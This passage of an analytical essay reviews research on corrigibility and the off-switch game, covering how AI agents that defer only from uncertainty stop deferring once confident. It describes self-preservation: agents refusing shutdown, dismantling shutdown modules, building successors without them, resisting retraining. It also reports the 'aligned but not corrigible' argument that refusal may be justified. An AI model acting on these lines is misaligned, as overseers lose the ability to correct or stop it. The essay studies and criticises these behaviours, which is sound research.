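The last scenario uses a simple form of utility indifference. If the AI instead loses 0.01 by avoiding the point, the faulty AI lets the person shut it down, and she can again get 0.9. Carey considers this too fragile to rely on. For example, an AI might gain a little by dismantling its shutdown mechanism and using the parts for something else. It could also build a successor without the mechanism, which is why the table includes the condition about other machines.

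If the AI were made exactly indifferent and deferred to the person whenever it had no preference, it would be indifferent, and so have to defer, at every point where it could shut down. There would then be little reason to give it any autonomy.

### What shutdown should depend on

People need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed. Carey argues that the button therefore should not depend on the programmers having got the prior and the reward function right. To rely on uncertainty alone, the programmers would have to make the AI uncertain about everything that could matter. They would also have to approximate Bayesian updating, and a mistake in any approximation could remove the AI's reason to shut down.

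Having the AI check its own model may not help, because the error may also affect the check. Milli and colleagues had suggested that a robot follow orders for a while, and then defer permanently if its model has predicted them badly. Carey imagines an AI that registers shutting down and some harmful action as the same action. Its predictions of the person's orders look perfect, but whenever it performs this action, it does the harmful one. It passes the check and ignores shutdown orders from then on.

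Carey proposes a shutdown method that relies on weaker assumptions. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, would monitor for shutdown commands and override the rest of the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it. These conditions should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the set of available actions is wrong.

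The hard-coded AI already has the override but lacks a reliable reason not to avoid it. Carey offers no design that provides one, though he thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework.

Carey and Everitt later proposed an algorithm that lets a system pursue its goal only under three constraints. It must obey shutdown orders, ensure that people would give one when needed, and avoid becoming so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm. They prove that an agent meeting these constraints leaves people no worse off on average than they would be under a neutral baseline. But to apply the second and third constraints exactly, designers would need to know what people really want. They acknowledge that designers who could specify this would have much less need for correction, so they suggest looking for approximations. In 2026, *The Veto Variable*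 still cites Carey's result as a limit on deference in assistance games.

### How small a change removes deference

Freedman and Gleave showed that a robot with the right reward function can also refuse to shut down if the rules of the off-switch game change slightly. In their version, the robot can choose among several actions, do nothing for a round, or propose a whole plan, such as asking before every step. The person can tell it to shut down but cannot force it to. Freedman and Gleave then drop three assumptions of the original game, one at a time: that it lasts one round, that the person never makes mistakes, and that asking her has no drawback.

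Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the woman tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, it would have no reason to refuse. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the other action in the next. She then agrees, and the robot gets a total of 99 over the remaining rounds. In general, such a robot will not shut down while it has other actions that might be worth proposing. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's claim that an agent may resist shutdown because it expects to learn, although this robot still relies on the woman to teach it.

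The woman could give only two answers, so she couldn't reject the bad action without telling the robot to shut down. Freedman and Gleave therefore let her say "wait" as well. If she tells the robot to shut down anyway, it can conclude that neither action is worth taking, and it has no reason to stay on.

This repair is itself sensitive to human error. Suppose the robot thinks the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and that the woman says "shut down" when she means "wait" one time in a hundred. After an order to shut down, the robot gives the second action about a 1 per cent chance of being good. If the action is good, the robot can earn 99 by staying on, and if it is bad, the robot loses nothing by asking about it. Staying on is therefore worth about 0.98, so the robot refuses to shut down even though it is 99 per cent sure she meant the order.

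Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes as plans get longer and more complicated, so a robot that knows this will disregard more human orders. They suggest that people approve only plans in which the robot asks before each small step. A reader of the post objected that small steps can be hard to judge too. For example, someone asked to approve each bit that an AI sends over the internet would have little idea what the message would do.

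Asking before every step also takes up people's time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, asks whether it should shut down. They say it would be so annoying as to be practically useless. If the robot takes that time into account, it will sometimes act without asking. It will still shut down if told to, but Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call it corrigible.

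They also point out that the robots in their examples mostly wait or ask for more information when they fail to shut down, and are unlikely to do what the person has just rejected. They suggest that corrigibility may therefore "fail gracefully". This is plausible when the robot takes a refusal to mean that the action is bad. Carey's faulty AI does not, and it goes ahead with the action the person is trying to stop.

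The same reader argued that human error does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people err and its prior is broad enough. On this view, the trouble after full updating comes from a wrong model of people or a wrong prior. Carey's games support this, because a person can give perfect orders in them and still lose 50.

Two later models of the off switch do not address this problem. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, both players know the rules and the payoffs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* assumes that the human and the robot both know the prior. In its conclusion, the paper describes this as unlikely in real applications and leaves the effect of different priors to future work.

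## The replies: whether losing deference is a fault, 2019 to 2026

Carey's faulty AI ignores a shutdown order because its programmers made a mistake. If they had made no mistake, the AI would still stop deferring once it had learned enough, but it would then be doing what the person wanted. Since 2019, writers have disagreed about whether losing deference is a fault in that case, and about how likely the case is.

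### Russell's two answers

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) tells the hotel story with a robot, Robbie, and a woman, Harriet, then asks whether Robbie will stop deferring to her as it learns what she wants. He calls this a ticklish question with two possible answers, "yes and yes".

Losing deference is harmless if Robbie's prior gives some probability, however small, to the preferences Harriet really has, because Robbie then becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain. If she values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88, it will eventually learn this. It will then always do what she would have done in its place, so she will never want to switch it off and won't care whether it would let her.

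Russell also describes a less benign way for a robot to stop deferring. Suppose Robbie starts out sure that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents. If the true value is lower, Robbie will end up certain that it is 25 cents, the closest value it considers possible. Russell writes that Robbie will then resemble the old AI systems with fixed objectives. It will pursue the wrong objective without asking permission, and it won't let Harriet turn it off.

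Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time. In the office-supplies game, Robbie makes ninety staples whether it believes a paperclip is worth 12 cents or 25. But suppose someone offers four paperclips for each of Harriet's staples. Robbie values four paperclips at a dollar and a staple at 75 cents, so it accepts. Harriet values them at 48 and 88 cents, so she loses 40 cents on every trade, and Robbie has no reason to ask her. Russell's own examples are more serious, such as a robot that has to weigh quality against length of life for someone very ill.

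Russell's remedy for a prior that excludes the truth is for designers to give some probability to every logically possible preference. Harriet may want to get rid of staples, so Robbie has to allow for negative values. She may value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, which no single number can describe. She may also care about something that is not on Robbie's list, so Russell wants Robbie to allow for an unlimited number of unknown attributes. When her choices make no sense in terms of the attributes it knows, Robbie should infer that something else matters to her and try to work out what. Russell knew of no working example of such a robot.

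Later in the chapter, Russell considers forbidding a robot to disable its off switch. He expects a sufficiently intelligent machine to find a way around any such rule, for example by surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He concludes that the best solution is to make the machine want to defer. His reasoning makes a robot that has become certain of the wrong preferences more worrying than he suggests, because it would no longer want to defer and a prohibition would not stop it.

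*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019), a review by someone who had worked at Russell's research centre, raised fully updated deference as an objection to the book. The reviewer thought Russell had partly answered it by insisting on a prior that includes the truth and by letting the robot add new attributes. But even with a good prior, an AI might work out how a person acts in every situation, update, and then no longer let her correct it. The reviewer allowed that this may be fine if we are really confident that her true preferences follow from how she acts.

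The reviewer's larger worry was that the uncertainty approach needs many components to be close enough to correct. For example, the AI builds its own model of the world and has to locate in it the person whose preferences it is learning. If it picks out something slightly different from her, it will infer preferences that are not hers.

### If the agent is right to refuse

The benign case suggests a way to use Yudkowsky's argument for the opposite conclusion. The agent scores 0.6 by shutting down and 0.99 by staying on until it has learned which of three utility functions is correct. If one of the three is exactly what people want, they get 0.99 when the agent refuses to shut down and only 0.6 when it obeys.

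A defender of the uncertainty approach can reply that if the agent is right that shutting down would be bad for people, it's hard to see why they should want it to shut down. If the agent is wrong, it has made a mistake, and more capable systems should make fewer mistakes. On this view, the trouble comes from two other sources. The designers may have given the agent a prior that excludes the truth, which everyone agrees they should avoid, or competition may lead developers to favour systems that act effectively over systems that keep track of what they don't know. A bug could also give the agent false beliefs, but bugs threaten almost every design.

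This defence sets aside the case that first worried people, in which the agent learns the wrong values. They wanted corrigibility as protection against this, because they expected either an error in the agent's assumptions or evidence that fitted several goals equally well. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring when it becomes confident of the wrong goal, which is when the protection is needed.

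Making an agent more capable doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it doesn't correct a wrong rule for deriving the agent's goal. The household robot that keeps a woman supplied with cigarettes, for example, is making no mistake by its own rule.

If a computer can calculate the true utility function, a prior that includes it is easy to describe. The prior gives some probability to every possible computer program, with more for the shorter ones. But the designers still have to decide what the programs score, which might be camera images or whole histories of the world. They also have to specify how likely a person is to act as she does if a given program describes what she wants. This is again the model of human behaviour, which a broad prior over programs does not supply.

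If people had a prior and a model they trusted, they could run most of the learning in advance and inspect the result before putting it into a powerful agent. That seems sensible whatever one thinks of the argument. But the agent would still have something to learn after its release, and it would have less reason to defer as it learned.

Another reason for optimism is that full updating may be a long way off. The study of how people think might advance along with AI, so that designers always had a model good enough for the systems of the day. They would then have to keep replacing each model with a better one. An agent confident in its current model has a reason to prevent the replacement, so this plan works best while systems are still too weak to prevent it.

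### Whether watching needs permission

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, published on 3 October 2022, includes a short debate in which Russell raises several objections to the post and Yudkowsky answers them. One objection is that the AI would eventually let itself be shut off. Russell points out that staying on to learn is an action, which a robot in the off-switch game could first propose. If the action is "do nothing, keep observing", the robot may be unsure whether people will allow it, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it should propose the action and let them decide. Russell asks "what's the issue?" if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

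He is right in some cases, because an agent that wants to learn can still have a reason to defer. In the earlier example, the agent gains 0.39 by staying on to learn rather than shutting down. Suppose it also sees a 5 per cent chance that staying on would do harm worth −10 compared with shutting down, and believes that people know whether it would. Staying on without permission is then worth 0.95 × 0.39 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.13, while asking first is worth 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.37. The agent therefore asks, and shuts down if they say no.

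But the agent's doubt about the harm can disappear with learning, like its other doubts. Once the agent is sure that staying on does no harm, it gains nothing by asking people, and it loses something if they might refuse by mistake.

People may also object less to the watching than to what the agent will do afterwards. The agent counts its later actions as a benefit, because it expects to have learned the right goal by then. If its way of learning is faulty, people can see that letting it continue would be harmful while the agent is certain it would be good. Russell's reply works for an agent that doubts whether it should go on learning, but not for one that is confident in a faulty way of learning.

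### Whether a reasonable prior is enough

Russell objects that the paperclip-making AI in the blog post, which is unsure only of the colour, is 100 per cent certain of a very bad goal. In his view, this could happen only if someone gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to everything except humans wanting paperclips in one of three colours. His agent would start from a weak prior, spread over many possibilities, and gradually converge. As long as it could learn more, it would choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing.

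This complaint is fair about the example but too strong as a general claim, because an agent can converge on a false belief even if its prior includes the truth. The robot that took requests for chocolate as a sign of embarrassment about vanilla started by giving both flavours an even chance. A cleaning robot whose owner never looks under the bed can't find out whether she cares about what is there, however broad its prior. Neth likewise argues that valuing learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn people's actual preferences.

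The post's author concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. In the author's view, everything Russell writes makes sense if this can't happen, and everything Yudkowsky writes makes sense if it can. The answer determines whether people come to harm, but not whether they can shut the agent down, since Yudkowsky expects even an agent with a perfect model to refuse.

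### When the agent stops looking

Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops exploring and acts when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, so it does not need to be certain first. He adds that the agent can foresee this point and will defend itself before reaching it.

An online post, *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, supports him on the stopping point. It argues that people who hope uncertainty will make an agent cautious should look at how much the agent expects to learn. Its measure is the average divergence of the agent's later beliefs from its present ones,

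E[KL(*P*ₜ₊ₘ ‖ *P*ₜ)],

where *P*ₜ is the agent's belief at time *t*, *m* is the number of steps it looks ahead, and KL measures how poorly the present belief approximates the later one.

The gardening robot gives a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting the tree gone, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). It expects to gain 0.19 bits by reading a garden plan if there is one in the shed, and nothing if there is no plan or other evidence. It is equally uncertain in both cases, but it has a reason to wait before cutting the tree down only if there is a plan to read. The post adds that the expected gain of an agent following its own policy will fall towards zero fairly quickly.

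By that time, the agent would need a good idea of what people want, but not a perfect one. A commenter on the post points out that a household robot may never work out the best cleaning schedule, and that this is basically fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

An agent may also stop while there is still something to learn. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the exchange that it stops looking for evidence once the search would lose more value than the evidence would add. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that a plan is worth 100 and sees a 5 per cent chance that it is worth −100. Finding out for certain would gain it 5 on average. If the search would lose it 6, the agent goes ahead with the plan and accepts the 5 per cent chance of a disaster.

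A defender of assistance games can answer that an agent with a long future would be extremely patient. If it has a billion years to use the universe, a thousand-year delay takes up only a millionth of that time. The delay is worthwhile if it brings more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows, even if the agent learns only a single bit about what people want in that time. Avoiding a catastrophe would matter to it at least as much as a doubling, so it has a strong reason to get such questions right.

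The calculation assumes that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as about the present. If it valued each year's results 1 per cent less than those of the year before, it would lose more than 99.99 per cent of the total value by waiting a thousand years. The calculation also assumes that the agent interprets the evidence correctly, whereas the robot with the wrong theory of ice cream would only become more certain of vanilla over a thousand years.

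Patience also does not make an agent easier to stop. An agent that plans to learn for a thousand years has to stay on that whole time, so it has a reason to resist anyone who would end its research early. It might do very little damage in that time, but people would have lost control of it long before it finished learning.

### How much a small error would cost

Russell also considers a prior that excludes people's true utility function *U*\* but includes another, *U*′, that differs from it by only 0.1 per cent, meaning that an AI maximising *U*′ would give people at least 99.9 per cent of what they would get from one maximising *U*\*. He thinks this would probably still be far better than anything they could achieve without help. Yudkowsky answers that for any rule anyone knows how to state, the agent's average utility function after learning would be far from human values, and that maximising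 it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell defines the size of the error by its result, so a 0.1 per cent error does little harm by definition. Yudkowsky is concerned with error in the rule itself, and he expects a wrong rule to produce a goal with terrible results. Errors that look equally small in the rule can be harmless or fatal, depending on how the things people value interact.

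Suppose there are a thousand things people value, and the agent provides all but one. If the value of a future is the sum of a thousand equal parts, people lose 0.1 per cent of it. If it is the product of those parts, they lose everything, because the other parts are worth nothing when one is missing. Human values probably include both things like good films, which people could lose and still enjoy the rest, and things like breathable air, which they could not. Russell's figure does not show which kind a learning agent is likely to miss.

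The blog post claims that its argument applies even if the agent's goal differs from people's by only 0.1 per cent. This is true in that the agent would still have a reason to refuse shutdown, but if the difference is 0.1 per cent in Russell's sense, people would have little reason to want to shut it down.

### Moving the problem or making progress

The post also objected that an AI that works out human values only moves the problem up a level. Instead of having to write down their values correctly the first time, people have to get the rules for working out those values right the first time. Russell replies that by this argument computer science has never made any progress. His example is finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where it helps a great deal to write an algorithm and prove it correct.

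Yudkowsky partly agrees. He accepts that having an AI learn human preferences, instead of having people write them down, is progress towards an aligned sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good and is not meant to be stopped or corrected. But he denies that it is progress towards an AI that people can shut down. If people found the perfect rule for learning their preferences, the sovereign would do what they wanted but would not let them turn it off. A sovereign whose code was missing one line would not let them add the line.

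The square root is also an unusually convenient example, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying it by itself. An AI's account of what people want has no comparable check. People can test it on questions they have already thought about, but they may discover an error only when the AI does something they didn't expect, and by then they would need to be able to correct the AI.

### Aligned without being corrigible

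Some people don't mind that an agent might refuse to shut down. One commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. If the other difficulties with the approach somehow vanished, the commenter would be happy for a superintelligent system to maximise expected utility according to what it had learned, even though this "aligned but not corrigible" system would prevent people from shutting it down.

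An assistant that understands people well enough might be right to refuse a shutdown order. Similarly, a toddler in a rage may wish that its parents were dead, but nobody would call them disloyal for ignoring that wish if they wanted only what was best for the child. By then the assistant would in effect be pursuing a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because they expect to specify them incorrectly, but that worry has much less force if the agent has spent a very long time learning its goal from the right kind of evidence.

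The comparison with parents leaves out the limits on parents' power. If parents are wrong about what is good for a child, relatives, teachers or a court can step in, and the child will eventually grow up and leave. People who built an AI that would not let itself be shut down might have nobody to appeal to.

Someone can accept that a well-specified assistant may refuse shutdown and still worry about building one, because such an assistant may leave its designers little room for error. If its model of how people reveal their wishes is slightly wrong, it might learn a slightly wrong goal. A very powerful agent could cause a catastrophe by pursuing that goal, and the designers would have no way to stop it.

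It isn't obvious that a small error would go that far. People give an enormous amount of evidence, in what they say and in nearly everything they do, that they do not want to be killed. An agent would have to misread almost all of it to conclude otherwise.

People's actions give much less evidence of what they want when the possible futures are unlike anything they have experienced. An agent that learns from actions infers people's wishes from the outcomes those actions make more likely. Everyday actions rarely make one distant future more likely than another, so the agent's conclusions about such futures would depend heavily on the details of its model. People could tell the agent which futures they would hate, but this would help only with the ones they thought to mention, and the agent would also need a good model of when to believe them.

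### Whether permanent deference asks too much

Another reply is that no rational agent could defer forever from uncertainty, because it would have to let people change their minds endlessly and never conclude that they were confused or lying. On this view, it is unfair to define "corrigibility" to include permanent deference and then call it impossible. A good Bayesian agent would keep listening as long as people corrected it for good reasons, and would stop only if they habitually made unreasonable demands.

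An agent that has learned everything it can may also start learning again. Suppose it thinks it understands people perfectly, and then they try to shut it down in obvious fear, an event it had given a one-in-a-billion chance. This is about 30 bits of evidence that something is wrong. The agent would do better to suspect that the right hypothesis is missing from its list than to conclude that it has seen an extraordinary coincidence. It should then look for new hypotheses that fit both the old evidence and the new. Russell wants Robbie to do much the same when Harriet's choices make no sense.

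The faulty AI in Carey's game assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time. Because it is sure that the risky option is better, it assigns a low probability to her ordering the safe one. If her mistakes were independent, five such orders in a row would have a probability below one in ten billion. An agent that responded to such unlikely orders by looking for new hypotheses might discover the sign error in its formula. But Bayesian updating only shifts probability among the hypotheses an agent already has, so the designers would have to build the search for new ones separately. The search would also have to start early, because the AI in Carey's game takes the risky option after the first order.

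An agent can recover from a wrong model if the model makes people's behaviour look inexplicable, but it has much less chance if the model fits their behaviour well and leads the agent to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the woman who loves chocolate ice cream asks for it four days out of five and for vanilla on the fifth. Her robot expects exactly this behaviour from an embarrassed vanilla lover, so the odds in favour of vanilla rise by a factor of about 1.6 every five days, and the robot sees nothing that it can't explain.

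The objection is strongest against a demand that an agent remain uncertain forever. An agent can meet the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button without believing that people are right to press it, because the conditions concern what the agent has an incentive to do. People often follow instructions that they are sure are mistaken, and an agent could do the same without contradiction, though Bayesian uncertainty alone would not make it do so.

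### Shutdown when catastrophe threatens

Thorstad narrows the demand instead. Different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances, so a specification should say when the agent has to shut down. For arguments about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, Thorstad asks for an agent that:

1. shuts down on request in circumstances where its actions would lead to such a catastrophe;
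2. does not try to prevent requests to shut down in those circumstances;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Unlike Soares and colleagues, Thorstad allows the agent to bring about its own shutdown. If the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, encouraging people to shut it down may well be good.

By this standard, many of the agents in earlier examples behave acceptably. Rob can ignore a mistaken refusal and book Alice's hotel, and a self-driving car can ignore a toddler's instructions. Thorstad grants that it may be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but argues that agents that sometimes disobey are very different from agents that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

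Thorstad also questions a formal argument for expecting agents to go badly wrong in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied agents that learn a reward function in training and then face a situation the training did not cover. They assumed the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. If one such function favours shutting down in the new situation, others favour staying on, and there are more of these when the agent has more ways to carry on. Most agents would then avoid shutdown.

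Thorstad compares this to a person who finds someone's unattended albino snake. She could walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. Having many options does not make her less likely to walk away, because she has learned not to steal, and that lesson applies whatever the snake's colour. Leading AI systems also generalise from what they have learned, though imperfectly. This supports Russell's hope that a learned goal will not be wildly wrong in a new situation. It is weaker evidence about a very powerful agent that changes the world so much that old lessons no longer clearly apply.

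Another difficulty with requiring shutdown only in certain circumstances is that a faulty agent may not recognise them. Carey's AI is sure that the risky option is good even when it is disastrous. An agent that must shut down whenever its actions would in fact lead to a catastrophe must do so even when it sees no danger. Because it can't tell these cases from harmless ones, it must obey in many harmless ones too. The narrow requirement is then almost as demanding as the general one, unless the agent treats the request itself as strong evidence of danger. Thorstad expects agents to do this, but an agent confident enough in the wrong goal would not.

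Thorstad's narrower demand also has a practical motive. Making a system safer can make it less useful, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. One example comes from a training method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that discourages agents from caring how long they run. In a small grid world, an agent collecting coins can stop after two steps or press a button and continue for three more. A fully trained agent chooses between the two at random, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer run. People may be willing to accept such losses to prevent a catastrophe, but they should first know how likely the catastrophe is.

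### What the two sides agree on

Russell and Yudkowsky agree that an agent that defers only from uncertainty will stop deferring when it has learned enough. They also agree that this would be harmless if the agent had learned what people really want, and dangerous if it had learned something very different. Yudkowsky says an aligned sovereign could save everyone without solving corrigibility. Russell says a robot whose prior is too narrow would behave like a machine with a fixed objective.

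They disagree about how likely the agent is to learn the wrong thing and how bad the result would be. The commenters and Thorstad also ask what people would lose by insisting on control. To see how these questions fit together, suppose people can build either an agent that always obeys shutdown orders or one that eventually stops deferring. Let *p* be the probability that the agent learns a goal bad enough for people to want to stop it.

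| | The agent learns a good goal | The agent learns a bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| It always obeys shutdown orders | 1 − *c* | 0 |
| It eventually stops deferring | 1 | −*H* |

Here *c* is what people lose through mistaken shutdowns and weaker performance, and *H* is the harm done by an agent they can't stop. The agent that stops deferring is the better choice only if

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *H*).

If *c* is 0.05, *p* has to be below 4.8 per cent when *H* is 1 and below 0.5 per cent when *H* is 10.

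Anyone who assumes that the assistant is well specified sets *p* to zero, and permanent deference then brings only losses. Russell expects *p* to be small if designers choose a broad prior. Yudkowsky puts *p* close to 1 for any rule that people now know how to write, and *H* at its maximum. Thorstad thinks the arguments for a high *p* need more support and warns against underestimating *c*. None of them has measured *p*, and it can't be measured with the off-switch models, because their designers decide in advance whether the agent's assumptions are correct.

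## Attempts to keep deference within the uncertainty approach

Designers who don't want to rely on an agent learning the right goal can try to give it a lasting reason to defer. However long it has been learning, the agent must still expect to learn something from a human decision that it can't learn more easily in another way. Several proposals try to achieve this while keeping deference based on uncertainty.

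### Uncertainty that nobody can resolve

The most direct fix is to make the agent uncertain about something that no evidence can settle. But this uncertainty supports deference only if the human can resolve it. Otherwise, the agent averages over the possibilities and acts on the result, as the gardening robot did when there was no plan in the shed.

Suppose Rob's best guess is that a hotel booking is worth 10 to Alice, and that three independent things could make it worth more or less. The first is her taste, with a standard deviation of 10, which Rob can learn from her reviews. The second is her mood that day, with a standard deviation of 5, which only she knows. The third is whether something will go wrong at the hotel, with a standard deviation of 20, which neither of them can know in advance. Alice decides according to her taste and mood. Before Rob reads the reviews, its incentive to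 defer, Δ, is 1.13. If Rob's best guess is still 10 after reading them, Δ falls to 0.04.

The risk of something going wrong at the hotel is the largest source of Rob's uncertainty, but it adds nothing to Δ, so a designer could make it a hundred times larger without making Rob any more willing to ask. Alice's mood keeps Δ above zero only as long as Rob can't infer it from her behaviour, and Yudkowsky objected that whatever guides people's decisions usually shows in what they do.

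### Preferences that keep changing

People change their minds, so an agent that knew exactly what they wanted yesterday may be uncertain today. Suppose a woman drinks either coffee or tea, and each day there is a 2 per cent chance that she switches. Her robot sees what she drinks, so every morning it is 98 per cent sure what she wants, and it never gets surer than that. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −10.

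If the woman never answers wrongly, Δ stays at 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 forever. But if she answers wrongly more than 2 per cent of the time, the robot stops asking. When a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, the robot asks only if she changes her mind more often than she answers wrongly.

If the robot had been away for a month, there would be a 35 per cent chance that she now preferred the other drink, and it would still defer to her even if many more of her answers were wrong. But it can remove most of this uncertainty by watching her. It may also notice that she drinks tea whenever she has a cold, and it has no reason to ask about a change it can predict. Changing preferences therefore preserve deference only when people notice a change before the agent can, which happens less often as the agent becomes more capable.

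This repair can also give the agent a reason to interfere with a person's preferences. If the robot could stop the woman's taste from changing, it would earn 10 every day instead of the 9.8 it gets by asking. Whether it would do so depends on whether its scoring rule counts the preferences she would otherwise have had.

Developers can also change the agent itself. *The Veto Variable* points out that people often intervene in current systems by retraining them, without any visible shutdown, and leaves open whether a continually retrained system can have a settled goal. But retraining would not give such a system a reason to accept the next change; it would only let developers make that change while they still could.

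### People as the only source of evidence

A designer could take away Alice's reviews, along with every diary and recording, so that Rob could learn about her only from her decisions.

This is not enough, because past decisions are also evidence about later ones. The coffee robot in the example based on Milli and colleagues' model learns only from orders and still ends up ignoring one order in ten. How quickly a robot stops deferring depends on how well it generalises. If past decisions remove three-quarters of the variance in its belief about a new action, they halve the standard deviation. That can cut Δ to about a fifth or far less if the best guess stays the same, as in the earlier table.

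A robot that could not generalise at all would never stop asking, but it would also keep proposing bad hotels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same loss when they exaggerated a robot's uncertainty.

### Making one signal strong enough

One can try to make a person's signals clear enough to outweigh whatever the agent believes, instead of keeping the agent uncertain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do this in their block-building game, where a robot that initially favours the tall shape may leave a person no way to get the wide one. They call a robot corrigible if, whatever its prior, the person has a move that makes it help with her actual goal. This definition is narrower than the one by Soares and colleagues because it concerns redirecting a willing helper and involves no off switch.

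The robot interprets a person's moves in several steps. It first models a person who builds as if she were alone. It then models a simple robot that interprets moves as if that person had made them and sometimes chooses the worse reply. Next, it models a second person, who chooses her moves with that simple robot in mind, and interprets the real person's moves as if this second person had made them.

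Suppose the prior probability of the wide shape is 0.2, each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one −1. With a moderate amount of randomness in the simple robot's replies, the moves are worth this much to the person:

| Her goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Her better move therefore reveals her goal, but only because the simple robot sometimes slips at random. If it never slipped, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and a person who wanted the wide one would have no reason to prefer either move.

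The paper's main theorem is that, when each goal has its own free signal, this reasoning gives both players the best strategies for the rest of the game, in the limit where they choose perfectly. The proof relies on the robot becoming certain of the goal after one signal. From then on, the robot acts as if someone had told it the goal at the start, so in effect it becomes fully updated very quickly.

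The goal never changes in this game, and a perfect human player never sends the wrong signal, so she has nothing to correct later. If she did make a mistake or change her mind, a robot that had assigned zero probability to every other goal could not learn this from any later signal.

A designer could have the robot keep a little probability on every goal and interpret each move afresh. This works well only with a person who almost never errs. Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 20 per cent, and the person would then put her block at the side 99 per cent of the time if she wanted the wide shape and 10 per cent of the time if she wanted the tall one. A block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape to 71 per cent, and the robot builds it. But if the robot is already 99 per cent sure of the tall shape, the same move by the same person raises the probability of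 the wide shape only from 1 to about 2 per cent, because the robot expects her to signal less carefully when a signal is unlikely to have much effect. The robot therefore learns less from her moves as it becomes more confident, which makes it harder to redirect.

The method also assumes that people know they are sending signals. If the prior for the wide shape is 0.2 and people build as if they were alone, the robot misreads half of those who want the tall shape, so it builds the right shape 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a robot that always builds the tall one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised similar objections, but answer that their robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result even when its model of them is wrong.

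### Doubting the whole list of hypotheses

All these agents assume that one of their hypotheses is true. An agent that doubts this could defer even when the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis over the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention an early version of this idea in robotics, proposed by Bobu and colleagues in 2018. When a robot sees a person do something very unlikely under every hypothesis, it loses confidence in its understanding of the situation and typically chooses not to act.

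The ice-cream robot can be given this ability by adding the hypothesis that the woman wants something else. Suppose the robot initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. Suppose also that she would push the bowl away 2 per cent of the time if she wanted vanilla or chocolate, and half the time if she wanted something else. If she pushes it away once, the probability that she wants something else rises to 20 per cent. If she does it again, the probability rises to 86 per cent, and the robot then has good reason to stop and let her decide.

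But this doubt shrinks with ordinary experience. Each time she accepts the bowl, the odds of "something else" fall by about half. After ten such days, she has to refuse four times in a row before "something else" becomes more likely than not. After a hundred, she has to refuse twenty-three times. A robot that learns for a long time from people who behave as it expects comes to trust its list almost completely.

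The designer could prevent this by keeping the probability of "something else" at or above 1 per cent, so that two refusals are always enough. The robot would then have to believe that people may start to want something new on any day. Otherwise, it would see the 1 per cent minimum as an error in its own reasoning and might want to remove it.

The designer also has to decide how to score actions under "something else", since the robot doesn't know what the woman would want in that case. If bringing ice cream scores −10 there, the robot stops, but if that action gets the average of its other scores, the robot carries on. The new hypothesis also doesn't help when a wrong model predicts people's behaviour well, as happened with the robot that took requests for chocolate as a sign of embarrassment.

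### Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky suggested that an agent might need to doubt its reasoning more deeply than this. When programmers reach for the off switch, they believe that the agent will come to the wrong conclusion about its goal even after it takes their action into account. He wanted an agent that could believe this about itself, and he compared such a belief to the decision theory problem Death in Damascus.

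In this problem, you must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die in one of the two cities. Death, who is excellent at predicting what people do, tells you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Deciding to stay is strong evidence that Death will be in Damascus, so you should flee. But deciding to flee is strong evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so you should stay.

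Yudkowsky's agent would be in a similar position, except that it could also shut down. It would believe that any goal it settled on would be wrong, and that people would do better without it. In the earlier worked example, an agent that might fail to learn its goal and not notice the failure shuts down if it thinks its chance of success is below 0.61. An agent that expected all its reasoning to end in error would put that chance near zero, so it would no longer gain by staying on to learn.

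A Bayesian agent can't easily hold such a belief. If it settles on the utility function it considers most probable, it can't also be sure that this function is wrong, because it would then have to give the function a probability of zero, and another would be more probable. With three hypotheses, the most probable one has a probability of at least ⅓, so the agent can be at most ⅔ sure that its conclusion is wrong. With a hundred, it can be up to 99 per cent sure, but this is ordinary uncertainty, which more evidence could remove.

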